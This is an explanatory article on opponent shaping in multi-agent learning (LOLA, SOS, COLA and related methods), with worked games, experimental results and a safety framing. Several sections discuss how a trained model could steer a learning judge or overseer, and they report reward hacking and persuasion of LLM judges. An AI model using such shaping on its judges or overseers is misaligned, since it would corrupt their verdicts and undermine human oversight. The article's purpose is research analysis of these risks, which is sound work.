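# Opponent Shaping: How Learning-Aware Agents Steer the Training of Co-Players and Judges

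## What is opponent shaping, and why does it matter for training with judges?

Opponent shaping is a family of techniques in multi-agent machine learning, the study of several learning systems that share an environment. An agent using these techniques chooses its behaviour partly to influence what another agent learns, and therefore how that agent acts later. The "opponent" can be any other agent in the game, and the two agents' interests may be opposed, shared or, most often, mixed.

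Opponent shaping matters for AI safety because developers increasingly train language models on the verdicts of other language models. A judge is the human or model whose verdicts supply the reward. Some developers keep retraining the judge on the outputs it grades, so the judge is learning too. A model under training might then raise its reward in a new way, by influencing what the judge learns.

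### The prisoner's dilemma

Most work on shaping starts from one small game. Two prisoners each choose to cooperate with the other or to defect. In the version that the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes, two cooperators serve a year each and two defectors serve two years each. If only one defects, the defector walks free and the other serves three. Counting years as negative payoffs, with the row player's first, gives this table:

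| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting saves a year whatever the partner does: 0 instead of −1, or −2 instead of −3. So both defect, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. (A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions.)

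When the game is repeated, a player can react to what the partner did before. The best-known way of doing so is tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose each round's payoff counts 0.96 times as much as the one before, as in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates averages −1 a round. One who always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, a weighted average of −1.92. Alternating between the two moves averages about −1.47. Cooperation is the best reply, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium at −1 each.

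But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at −2 each. The endlessly repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not settle which of them a pair of players will reach. That depends on how they learn. (If both know in advance which round is the last, the reasoning of the single game applies there, then to the round before, and so on back to the start, and only defection survives.)

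### How a naive learner learns

A learning agent's policy is determined by adjustable numbers called parameters. A player who remembers only the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma needs just five: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In tit-for-tat, the first-round probability and the two that follow a partner's cooperation are 1, and the two that follow a partner's defection are 0. A language model's policy is also determined by its parameters, but it has billions of them.

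Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' parameters. Agent 1's return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the return it can expect when the two policies meet. The gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₁ is the direction in which a small change to agent 1's own parameters raises that return fastest. Learning consists of many small moves in that direction:

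θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here δ is the step size. An agent that does only this is a naive learner. It improves its own payoff while treating everyone else as fixed.

Naive learners do badly in the prisoner's dilemma. Over 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of them ended at an average of −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent defection. A partner whose five probabilities start out random reacts only weakly to an agent's moves, so the agent's gradient nearly always favours slightly more defection. The same is true for the partner, so each agent soon faces a partner that defects more than before, and defecting is still the better move against it. Neither agent accounts for the other's learning when it computes its gradient.

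*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows the same problem in an even simpler game. One player controls a number x and has a loss of xy; the other controls y and has a loss of −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Yet each round of simultaneous gradient steps multiplies the squared distance from that point by 1 + α², where α is the step size, so the two naive learners keep spiralling away from the equilibrium, however small the steps.

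### Three ways to treat another learner

A naive learner assumes that its behaviour has no effect on its opponent. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, already described "best response" play as maximising one's payoff under this assumption. *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the opponent in this picture to a natural phenomenon, something to learn about but not to influence. In symbols, the agent improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂) while holding θ₂ fixed.

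A more careful agent can predict the step Δθ₂ that its opponent is about to take, given both current policies, and prepare for the opponent as it will be after that step. It improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), treating Δθ₂ as a constant. Letcher and colleagues call this method LookAhead and prove that it settles down near stable points where naive learning may not. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, LookAhead agents mostly defect, because defecting is the best response to a partner they foresee drifting towards defection.

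Shaping begins when the agent also counts its own part in the opponent's step. The opponent computes Δθ₂ from its experience of playing against θ₁. A different θ₁ would give a different step. So the agent improves

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁))

and its gradient now includes the effect of θ₁ on where the opponent goes next. Foerster and colleagues built the first method of this kind, LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma the extra term rewards reciprocity: if I return cooperation for cooperation, my partner's own gradient starts to point towards cooperating, and I gain from that. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and mostly learned tit-for-tat.

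The comparison between LookAhead and LOLA is among the cleanest evidence in this field. Both methods predict the same learning step by the same opponent, but only LOLA includes a term for how that step depends on the agent's own policy. Adding this term changes the outcome from defection to reciprocity. From here on, "shaper" means only an agent that accounts for this dependence.

### Commitment and the Stackelberg value

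Shaping has a simpler relative in game theory, which also supplies a yardstick for how much there is to gain. Take a game in which the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player one point more than Up in either column. The column player, expecting Down, picks Left. Down and Left is the only Nash equilibrium, and the row player gets 2 points from it.

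If the row player first commits to Up, publicly and irrevocably, the column player's best reply is Right, and the row player gets 3. It can do better by committing to a mixture, playing Up with probability 1/3 and Down otherwise. The column player is then indifferent between its two moves, and if it breaks the tie in the row player's favour, the row player averages 3⅔, the most it can get from any commitment. An agent's Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the best payoff it can get by committing first when the other side responds as well as it can.

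Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) note in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that this value is always at least as high as the same player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and often higher. The two are equal in constant-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. They are also equal in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because the partner defects whatever the player commits to, so the best the player can get by committing is −2.

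The row player can do without the public announcement if the column player learns from experience. If the row player plays Up somewhat more than a third of the time over many rounds, the column player will find that Right gives it a higher payoff and drift towards it. The row player loses something early on, since Down would have given it a higher payoff in every one of those rounds, but it makes up the loss later. A naive row player never accepts the early loss. It moves to Down, the column player learns to play Left, and both stay there.

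The simplest way to steer a learner is to hold to one strategy until it adapts. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) points out that each action changes the learner's accumulated experience, and that a shaper may profit by choosing actions that take the learner through states no fixed strategy would produce. In some games against some learners, a shaper can therefore beat the benchmark known as the Stackelberg value, which is the payoff from the best fixed commitment.

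### Persuading, exploiting and shaping a judge

It is easy to see shaping wherever a model gets a better verdict than it deserves. Most such cases are something else.

One of them is persuasion. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments at Google DeepMind in which one language model, Alice, proposes a solution to a mathematics problem and a second, Bob, criticises it. A third model reads the transcript and decides whether Alice was right, and that decision supplies the reward. Bob's critiques pointed to real mistakes, but they also used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary runs with no limit on the visible length of Bob's critiques, Bob fooled the judge often enough that accuracy collapsed. The judge stays the same from one debate to the next, so this persuasion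 affects only the verdict on the current transcript.

A model can also exploit a fixed flaw over the whole course of training. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a single model directly on the judge's verdicts, the judge's scores rose steadily while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that trained models eventually earned nearly the highest possible scores from the judges that trained them. According to a stronger judge that played no part in training, models severely gamed the reward when their training judge did not reason before scoring, but their answers steadily improved when it did. Neither experiment has a second learner to steer. The judge's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so the judge is part of the policy's environment.

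One way to tell shaping from exploiting a fixed flaw in the judge is to ask what would happen if the judge stopped updating. Exploiting the flaw would still earn reward, and probably more, because nobody would repair it. Shaping would lose the part of its reward that comes through the judge's later updates, because it needs a learner that updates on the interaction.

An agent with frozen weights can still be shaped if it learns from what is in its context. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against many randomly drawn strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, so that it learned to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt within a single game of 100 rounds. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion, a way of playing that makes cooperation the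 victim's best reply while the extortioner takes the larger share of the gains. The first agent was still learning during this training, but from the record of the game so far. By the same reasoning, a judge with frozen weights counts as a learner if it carries notes or past cases from one debate to the next, but not if it starts every case afresh. In a very long conversation the line between persuasion and shaping gets blurry, and it is probably not worth insisting on an exact boundary.

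### Why judges learn

Designers have good reason to let judges learn, because policies exploit frozen ones. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares the two directly. Its judge is a discriminator, which learns to tell a policy's responses from human demonstrations and whose score serves as the reward. When the discriminator was frozen, the policy could exploit a shortcut based on response length. Refitting the discriminator on the policy's recent responses suppressed the shortcut. In one set of comparisons with an instruction-tuned model, the policy trained with refitting reached 85.8%, against 58.1% with the frozen discriminator.

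*DynamicRubric*, a method from Tsinghua University and WeChat, goes further by training the judge in every round. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes an evaluator in which one part writes yes-or-no grading criteria and another, which is frozen, applies them. In each round the developers sample answers from the current policy, train the criteria-writer on those answers, and then train the policy on the resulting scores. The criteria-writer is rewarded for criteria that some answers pass and others fail, and the reward is highest when about half pass. Swapping every yes for a no would leave this reward unchanged, so the developers add a second one for agreeing with a separate set of ranked answers. The policy's answers therefore help determine the criteria that will next be used to score it, while the ranked answers partly constrain those criteria. A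 model trained this way now answers all AI queries in WeChat Search, tens of millions a day.

Slower versions of the same loop are common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "evaluator-policy co-adaptation" for the ordinary cycle in which developers retrain reward models, rewrite written principles, strengthen judges and then optimise policies against these updated evaluators. In this cycle, the developers do some of the learning from what the policy did.

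In these systems, a model's behaviour affects its judge's next update, which shaping requires. This doesn't mean that the policies shape their judges, because they train on the scores they get now, much as a naive learner does.

### The equilibrium and the steering participant

Designers of oversight protocols tend to defend them by the behavior they reward at equilibrium. For example, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues' *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium in which both debaters are honest. The research agenda in the UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists the question of which assumptions make such protocols fail as an open problem.

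Shaping methods come from research on cooperation, though the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that they can also be used for extortion. Their use against judges is an extrapolation that needs testing, because in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models to shape one another in repeated two-by-two games, not while arguing before a judge.

Still, the small games show how the equilibrium defence could fail. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant gains by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, but one may gain if its change leads the others to change too. In the game of Up and Down, the row player leaves the only equilibrium, loses a little at first, and ends up better off because the column player learns. The central question is whether a capable model could do the same to a judge, an overseer or a fellow debater, and so move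 a protocol away from the equilibrium its designers intended.

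## How does LOLA steer another agent's learning step?

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) is an update rule that adds one term to the naive learner's step. A LOLA agent steers another agent's learning only through this term. Foerster and colleagues derived the rule for two agents, and the derivation extends to any number.

### Deriving the rule

A LOLA agent climbs the gradient of its return as it will stand after the opponent's next learning step:

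V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

To write that step down, the agent has to assume something about how the opponent learns. LOLA assumes a naive learner:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the size of the learning step that the shaper assumes its opponent will take. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) point out that this rate may differ from the opponent's real learning rate, which will be important below.

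If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent, gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The raised T marks a transpose, so the product multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. Agent 1's return after the opponent's step is roughly its current return plus a term that is positive when the opponent's step points in a direction that raises agent 1's return.

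The last move is to differentiate with respect to θ₁, the only parameters agent 1 controls. The bonus is a product whose two parts both depend on θ₁, so the naive gradient gains two companions:

∇₁V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, labels the middle term "anticipate" and the last one "shape". Foerster and colleagues keep only the shaping term, which gives the LOLA rule:

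θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's return changes when the opponent's parameters shift a little. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ is a mixed second derivative that measures how the opponent's learning direction changes when agent 1 alters its own parameters. Their product is the direction in which agent 1 should move so that the opponent, still pursuing only its own return, learns something that raises agent 1's return. If the opponent's incentives don't respond to agent 1's behaviour, the mixed derivative is zero and agent 1 can't steer the opponent's learning.

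Hutter applies LOLA to a version of the ultimatum game. A proposer splits $10 either fairly, with $5 each, or unfairly, with $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. The responder accepts every fair split but may refuse an unfair one, which leaves both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept more often, because $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder also considers how its choices affect what the proposer learns. More fair offers would raise the responder's return, but the more unfair offers it accepts, the less the proposer gains by being fair. The shaping term multiplies these two effects, one positive and one negative, so it pushes the responder towards refusing. Suppose the proposer is fair half the time and the responder accepts half of the unfair offers. In Hutter's set-up with η = 1, the naive gradient is then 0.25 towards accepting and the shaping term is 0.5 towards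 refusing, so the responder learns to refuse unfair offers more often.

### The dependence that the original rule leaves out

The anticipation term exists because ∇₂V₁, the value to agent 1 of a given change in the opponent, depends on what agent 1 does. Foerster and colleagues treat ∇₂V₁ as a constant when they differentiate, which drops the term. They do this because LOLA is about shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and they left the effect of the missing term to future work. Letcher and colleagues restore the term, and their more stable variant of LOLA relies on it.

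Several later versions skip the expansion and differentiate V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly, which keeps both terms and the smaller ones that the expansion drops. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) report in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that this direct form generally gave better and more consistent results. Willi and colleagues call it "exact LOLA". In the 2018 experiments, "exact" instead describes agents that compute their derivatives from a formula rather than estimating them from play.

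### A game small enough to solve by hand

Let agent 1 choose a number x and agent 2 a number y, with payoffs

V₁ = −x²/2 + y

V₂ = −(y − x)²/2

Agent 1 wants y to be high and pays for moving x away from zero. Agent 2 only wants to match x.

Two naive learners settle at (0, 0), where Agent 1's payoff is 0. Agent 1's gradient is −x, so x shrinks to zero and y follows it. A LookAhead agent, which ignores its own influence on the opponent's step, also ends up at (0, 0).

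For the LOLA agent, ∇₂V₁ is 1, since each unit of y is worth one unit of payoff. Agent 2's gradient is x − y, which rises by one when x rises by one, so the mixed derivative is also 1. The update becomes

x ← x + δ(−x + η)

and x comes to rest at η. Agent 2 follows, both settle at (η, η), and agent 1 receives η − η²/2. The approximations cost nothing here, because V₁ is a straight line in y and ∇₂V₁ does not depend on x.

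| Look-ahead rate η | Where the agents settle | Agent 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.095 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | −1.5 |

Agent 2 gets its best possible payoff, 0, in every row. Agent 1 gains by first accepting a loss. Starting from (0, 0) with δ = 0.1 and η = 1, its first step raises x to 0.1 and lowers its payoff to −0.005, because y has not moved yet. If agent 2's real step size is 0.5, y then rises to 0.05 while x rises to 0.19, and agent 1's payoff is already positive, at about 0.032.

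The 0.5 in the table is agent 1's Stackelberg value, the most it can get by committing to some x in advance. Agent 2's best reply to any x is y = x, which gives agent 1 a payoff of x − x²/2, and this is largest at x = 1. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the leader a gradient that aims directly at this optimum. It adds the leader's direct gain to its gain through the follower, using the slope of the follower's best reply. That slope is 1 in this game, and LOLA uses η in its place, so the two rules agree exactly when η = 1. A look-ahead step of that size takes agent 2 all the way to its best reply. Fiez and colleagues also require the leader to learn more slowly than the follower, so that the follower stays close to its best reply as the leader moves.

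At η = 3, agent 1 acts as if each unit of x would bring three units of y, but each brings only one. Agent 1 gives up 4.5 to get 3 units of y, so it would have done better not to shape at all. The same is true for any η above 2.

A shaper can earn more in this game by overestimating its opponent's learning rate than by using the true one. Where x comes to rest depends only on the assumed rate. Agent 2's real rate determines how fast y catches up, and y never catches up if that rate is 2 or more. If the real rate is 0.1, a shaper that assumes exactly 0.1 earns 0.095, while one that overestimates it tenfold earns the full 0.5. The accurate estimate does badly because LOLA looks only one step ahead, and a slow learner's first step is a small part of its eventual response. Over ten steps agent 2 would cover about 65% of the distance to x, and a shaper using that figure would earn 0.44. Hutter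 notes more generally that using a look-ahead rate well above the opponent's real one amounts to looking several steps ahead. This equivalence has a limit, because a learner with a rate of 0.1 never moves beyond its best reply, however many steps it takes.

The ideal η depends on how sharply V₂ curves. It is 1 in this game, but it would be ½ if agent 2's payoff were −(y − x)², which curves twice as sharply. A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, and its payoff curves differently in different directions, so no single η is ideal for all of them.

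### Estimating the term from play

In larger games nobody has a formula for V₁ or V₂, so agents have to estimate the derivatives from episodes, which are complete plays of the game. Naive learners usually do this with policy gradients, which Foerster and colleagues extended to the mixed derivative. Their estimator multiplies each of the opponent's rewards by two vectors. One vector shows which changes to agent 1's parameters would have made its moves up to that reward more likely, and the other shows the same for the opponent. Averaged over enough episodes, these products equal ∇₁∇₂V₂.

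LOLA's original estimator needs many episodes because it multiplies two noisy quantities, which gives a noisier one. Foerster and colleagues played 4,000 episodes for each update. In *DiCE* (2018), a follow-up by Foerster, Farquhar and others, the original estimator showed no stable learning with batches of 64. *DiCE* replaced it with a simulation. The agent copies its opponent, plays episodes against the copy, and lets the copy take a learning step. It can repeat this any number of times. It then plays against the updated copy and differentiates the result with respect to its own parameters, through all of the copy's learning steps. With batches of 64, agents trained this way learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they could look several learning steps ahead.

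LOLA needs only the product of the mixed derivative with ∇₂V₁, and *DiCE* includes a way to compute such products without building the full table of derivatives. This makes policy size less of an obstacle, since the table would have a trillion entries for two policies with a million parameters each.

Researchers still use LOLA's original design, which adds a correction to an ordinary gradient. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) computes a shaping gradient once from a batch of episodes, then adds an equal share of it to each small update that PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes on that batch.

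All of these calculations use the opponent's parameters. When the agent can't see them, Foerster and colleagues have it fit a model to the opponent's observed moves, choosing the parameters that make those moves most likely. The fitted parameters then replace θ₂, and the agent refits them on recent data as the opponent changes. If the opponent is a neural network, the fit can reproduce its behaviour but not its parameters, because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, such as those that differ only in the order of the units within a layer.

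Zhao and colleagues show that LOLA's update depends on how the parameters encode a policy as well as on the policy itself, so two models that predict identical moves can lead to different updates. In one of their tests, agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma modelled each other, and each model stored the five cooperation probabilities in altered coordinates that could express exactly the same policies as the ordinary ones. Agents whose models used ordinary coordinates always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, while those whose models used the altered ones did so 23% of the time.

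### The 2018 experiments

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents of each type on two repeated games, the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time.

| Pair of agents | Probability of tit-for-tat | Average reward, prisoner's dilemma | Probability of equilibrium play, matching pennies | Spread of reward, matching pennies |
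|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact derivatives | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact derivatives | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The 20.8% probably includes partial credit for permanent defection, which agrees with tit-for-tat in two of the five situations a player can face. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, their average reward would be nearer −1.8. The reported average of −1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.14, is what one cooperating pair among fifty would produce. The rewards are safer evidence than the 20.8%, and they clearly show that LOLA changed the outcome.

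In matching pennies, LOLA agents settled on the equilibrium, while naive learners kept switching from one nearly fixed strategy to another in response to each other. This is weak evidence for shaping, because the stability may come entirely from predicting the opponent's step. In a zero-sum game V₂ is −V₁, and substituting that into the formulas turns the anticipation term and the shaping term into the same expression. The original LOLA rule is then identical to LookAhead, up to the tangent approximation. The two terms also coincide in the game with losses xy and −xy, where naive learners spiral outwards. With all step sizes at 0.1, adding either term instead shrinks the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 1% a round. The prisoner's dilemma can separate the effect of shaping from that of prediction, because LookAhead agents mostly defect there.

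Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms, none of which updates by the exact gradient step that LOLA assumes. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and ranked in the middle in matching pennies, so it can still work when the learning rule it assumes is somewhat wrong.

The most ambitious test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear one at a time. An agent earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. If both agents pick up coins of either colour, their scores average zero. The policies were recurrent neural networks, so all derivatives had to be estimated from samples. Over 10 runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins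 that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. When LOLA agents had to infer each other's policies, this fell to about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from ignoring colour.

Zhao and colleagues call these Coin Game results irreproducible. They found bugs in the original code, including one that always gave the coin to the red agent when both agents reached it at the same time. In their corrected version, LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin. They also used the *DiCE* form of LOLA, shorter episodes and a different network, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

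The researchers reproduced the prisoner's dilemma result when each agent set its five probabilities directly. In an equivalent version of the game, LOLA agents that used neural networks cooperated only 41% of the time after mutual cooperation and 15% of the time in the opening round. These are averages over 20 runs with the best settings the researchers could find. The neural network result is more relevant to language models, since the steering term was already unreliable in a small network.

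### Does shaping start an arms race?

If LOLA exploits the assumption that the opponent is naive, an opponent might do better still by assuming that it faces a LOLA agent. Second-order LOLA does this. It replaces the naive step in the derivation with a LOLA step, at the price of third derivatives. Foerster and colleagues compared the rules in the prisoner's dilemma, using exact derivatives. Each cell gives the row agent's average reward and then the column agent's:

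| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Against each of the three opponents, an agent gets a higher reward with LOLA than with naive learning. Against a naive opponent, for example, its reward rises from −1.99 to −1.28. Against a LOLA opponent, however, switching from LOLA to the second-order rule lowers the agent's reward from −1.04 to −1.17, even though only the second-order rule describes that opponent correctly. A pair of LOLA agents is therefore in equilibrium among these three rules. Foerster and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that agents would not keep moving to higher-order rules.

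The table covers one game, one step size and three closely related rules, and it omits the pairing of two second-order agents. Willi and colleagues also prove that the sequence of ever higher-order LOLA rules does not always converge, even in simple games. Most importantly, every agent in the table improves by small local steps, and Foerster and colleagues warned that an adversary using global search might still exploit LOLA.

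In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained a shaper that exploited a LOLA agent. The shaper averaged −0.73 and left the LOLA agent with −2.09, which is worse than permanent mutual defection. They trained this shaper with a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best. When they used PPO, which follows gradients, the two sides came out about even, at −1.03 and −1.02. So the absence of an arms race in 2018 applies to agents that follow gradients, and it doesn't show that a LOLA agent is safe from an opponent that searches more widely.

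### What the shaper needs to know

The formula cannot be computed without four pieces of information about the opponent:

- **Its parameters.** Both ∇₂V₁ and ∇₁∇₂V₂ are derivatives with respect to θ₂. A model fitted to the opponent's moves can stand in for them, with the losses seen in the Coin Game.
- **Its payoff.** The mixed derivative is a derivative of V₂. The sampled version uses the rewards that the opponent actually received, so watching its moves is not enough.
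- **Its learning rule.** The original method assumes plain gradient ascent.
- **Its step size.** This enters as η, and in the worked game a bad guess turned a gain of 0.5 into a loss of 1.5.

Even with all four, the method accounts only for the opponent's next update, a limit that Garcia Segura et al. and Lu et al. both stress. Against the slow learner in the worked game, the shaper therefore missed about four fifths of what it could have gained.

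A developer could in principle add such a term to the training of a debater whose judge is also learning. Computing it would require the judge's weights, training loss, optimiser and learning rate, all of which a developer who trains both models already has. The debater normally has none of these, so to steer the judge without the developer's help, it would have to learn from experience how the judge's learning responds to what it does.

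## What goes wrong when both sides look ahead, and how was it repaired?

LOLA's formula treats the opponent as a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents train together, each has the wrong model of the other. Each assumes the other will yield to its shaping, when the other is in fact trying to shape it too. This mistake does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where pairs of LOLA agents mostly end up cooperating, but in other games it leaves both worse off than if neither had tried to shape.

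### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues built a small game that shows the problem. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle, facing opposite directions. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, and negative numbers mean pedalling backwards. The bicycle runs smoothly only if x + y is close to zero, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Each tries to minimise its own loss:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

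L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Write s for x + y. Either rider's naive gradient is 2s − 2, so two naive riders come to rest at s = 1. Their losses then add up to 0. (Together they could reach −0.5, at s = ½, but neither has a reason to stop there.)

A LOLA rider also counts its effect on the other's next step. Rider 1 gains when y falls, at a rate of 2s. Raising x by one unit raises rider 2's gradient by 2, which makes rider 2 ease off. Rider 1 therefore has a reason to push harder, and with a look-ahead rate of η its gradient becomes

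2s − 2 − 4ηs

At s = 1 and η = 0.1 this equals −0.4 instead of 0, so rider 1 pushes forwards. Rider 2 reasons the same way and pushes too. They stop at s = 1/(1 − 2η) = 1.25, where their losses add up to 0.625. If both started from zero, each now has a loss of 0.3125, while two naive riders would each have a loss of 0. Letcher and colleagues call such agents "arrogant" because each assumes that the other will comply.

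Neither rider can escape by returning to naive learning on its own. If rider 2 does so while rider 1 keeps using LOLA, with equal step sizes, s settles near 1.11. At that value rider 1 still wants to push and rider 2 still wants to ease off, so x rises and y falls without end. Rider 1's loss keeps shrinking while rider 2's grows. The choice between the two learning rules is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because LOLA is better against either kind of partner, yet two LOLA riders do worse than two naive ones.

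The general defect is that LOLA often doesn't preserve fixed points. A fixed point is a setting of all the parameters at which every agent's own gradient is zero, so naive learners that reach it stay there. A learning rule preserves a fixed point if agents using that rule also stay there. LOLA agents often don't, because LOLA's shaping term can be non-zero at a fixed point.

Leaving a fixed point isn't always a mistake. In the matching game of the previous section, where agent 2 was rewarded only for copying agent 1's number, the LOLA agent left the fixed point at (0, 0) and gained up to half a point, and its opponent lost nothing. In the tandem game, by contrast, both agents try this at once, and each pushes against the other.

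### SOS: less shaping near a fixed point

Letcher and colleagues' repair, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1 and recalculates p at every step. At p = 1, the rule is LOLA with its anticipation term restored. At p = 0, it is LookAhead, which predicts the opponent's step without trying to influence it. LookAhead preserves every fixed point because the predicted step there is zero.

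SOS computes two upper limits on p and uses the smaller. For the first, if the shaping term opposes LookAhead's step, SOS reduces p enough that the combined step still points broadly the same way as LookAhead's. The second applies when the combined length of the agents' naive gradients drops below a chosen threshold. It then equals the square of the gradients' combined length, so shaping fades out as the agents approach a fixed point.

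In the tandem game, with the anticipation term restored and η = 0.1, LOLA riders stop at s = 4/3. At that point, LookAhead's part of the update would reduce each rider's force and the shaping part would raise it by the same amount. With the settings that Letcher and colleagues used, the direction test in SOS halves the shaping part there, so the riders keep reducing their force until s = 1. Over 300 runs, SOS riders ended with an average loss of 0 each, compared with 4/9 for LOLA riders. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA did.

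Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to stable fixed points, the counterpart of local minima when there are several losses, if the agents start close enough and take small enough steps. They also prove that, with small steps, SOS can settle only at fixed points. In the matching game the only fixed point is (0, 0), so a pair of SOS agents that settles at all gives up the half point that LOLA could win. These results apply to bad fixed points as well as good ones, and for the prisoner's dilemma the researchers set the threshold low so that shaping would not fade out near a poor one. SOS also computes p from all the agents' gradients together, so an agent can't adopt it alone without knowing everyone's losses.

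### COLA: agents that predict each other correctly

SOS limits the damage from the false assumption without correcting it. Higher-order versions of LOLA try to correct it, but Willi and colleagues show that they can fail badly in the tandem game. With a look-ahead rate of 1 and the riders at s = 1, a naive rider makes no change, while a LOLA rider would add 4 units of force, a second-order rider 12 and a third-order rider 28. Each additional order roughly doubles the push, and the sequence never converges.

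Their method, Consistent LOLA or COLA, looks directly for a pair of updates that predict each other. Let f₁ and f₂ be the changes that the two agents make to their parameters, given where both now stand. The pair is consistent if

f₁ = −η ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −η ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

everywhere. Each agent then takes the best small step given the other's actual step, including the way that step depends on its own parameters. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as neural networks and trains them to shrink the mismatch between the two sides of these equations. Only afterwards do the agents use the trained networks to update their policies. In the tandem game with η = 1, the squared mismatch was 128 for LOLA, 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA and practically zero for COLA.

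Researchers had suspected that inconsistency was what drove LOLA away from fixed points. Willi and colleagues proved otherwise. In the tandem game every point with s = 1 is a fixed point, and no consistent pair of linear updates preserves more than one of them. Their formula for the linear solutions makes it possible to compare the rules at η = 0.1:

| Learning rule | Where x + y settles | Summed loss |
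|---|---|---|
| Naive, LookAhead or SOS | 1 | 0 |
| COLA | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| LOLA, published rule | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| LOLA with the anticipation term | 1.33 | 0.89 |

Correct predictions remove part of the overshoot. The rest comes from shaping itself, because even a rider that knows exactly how its partner will respond gains by changing that response.

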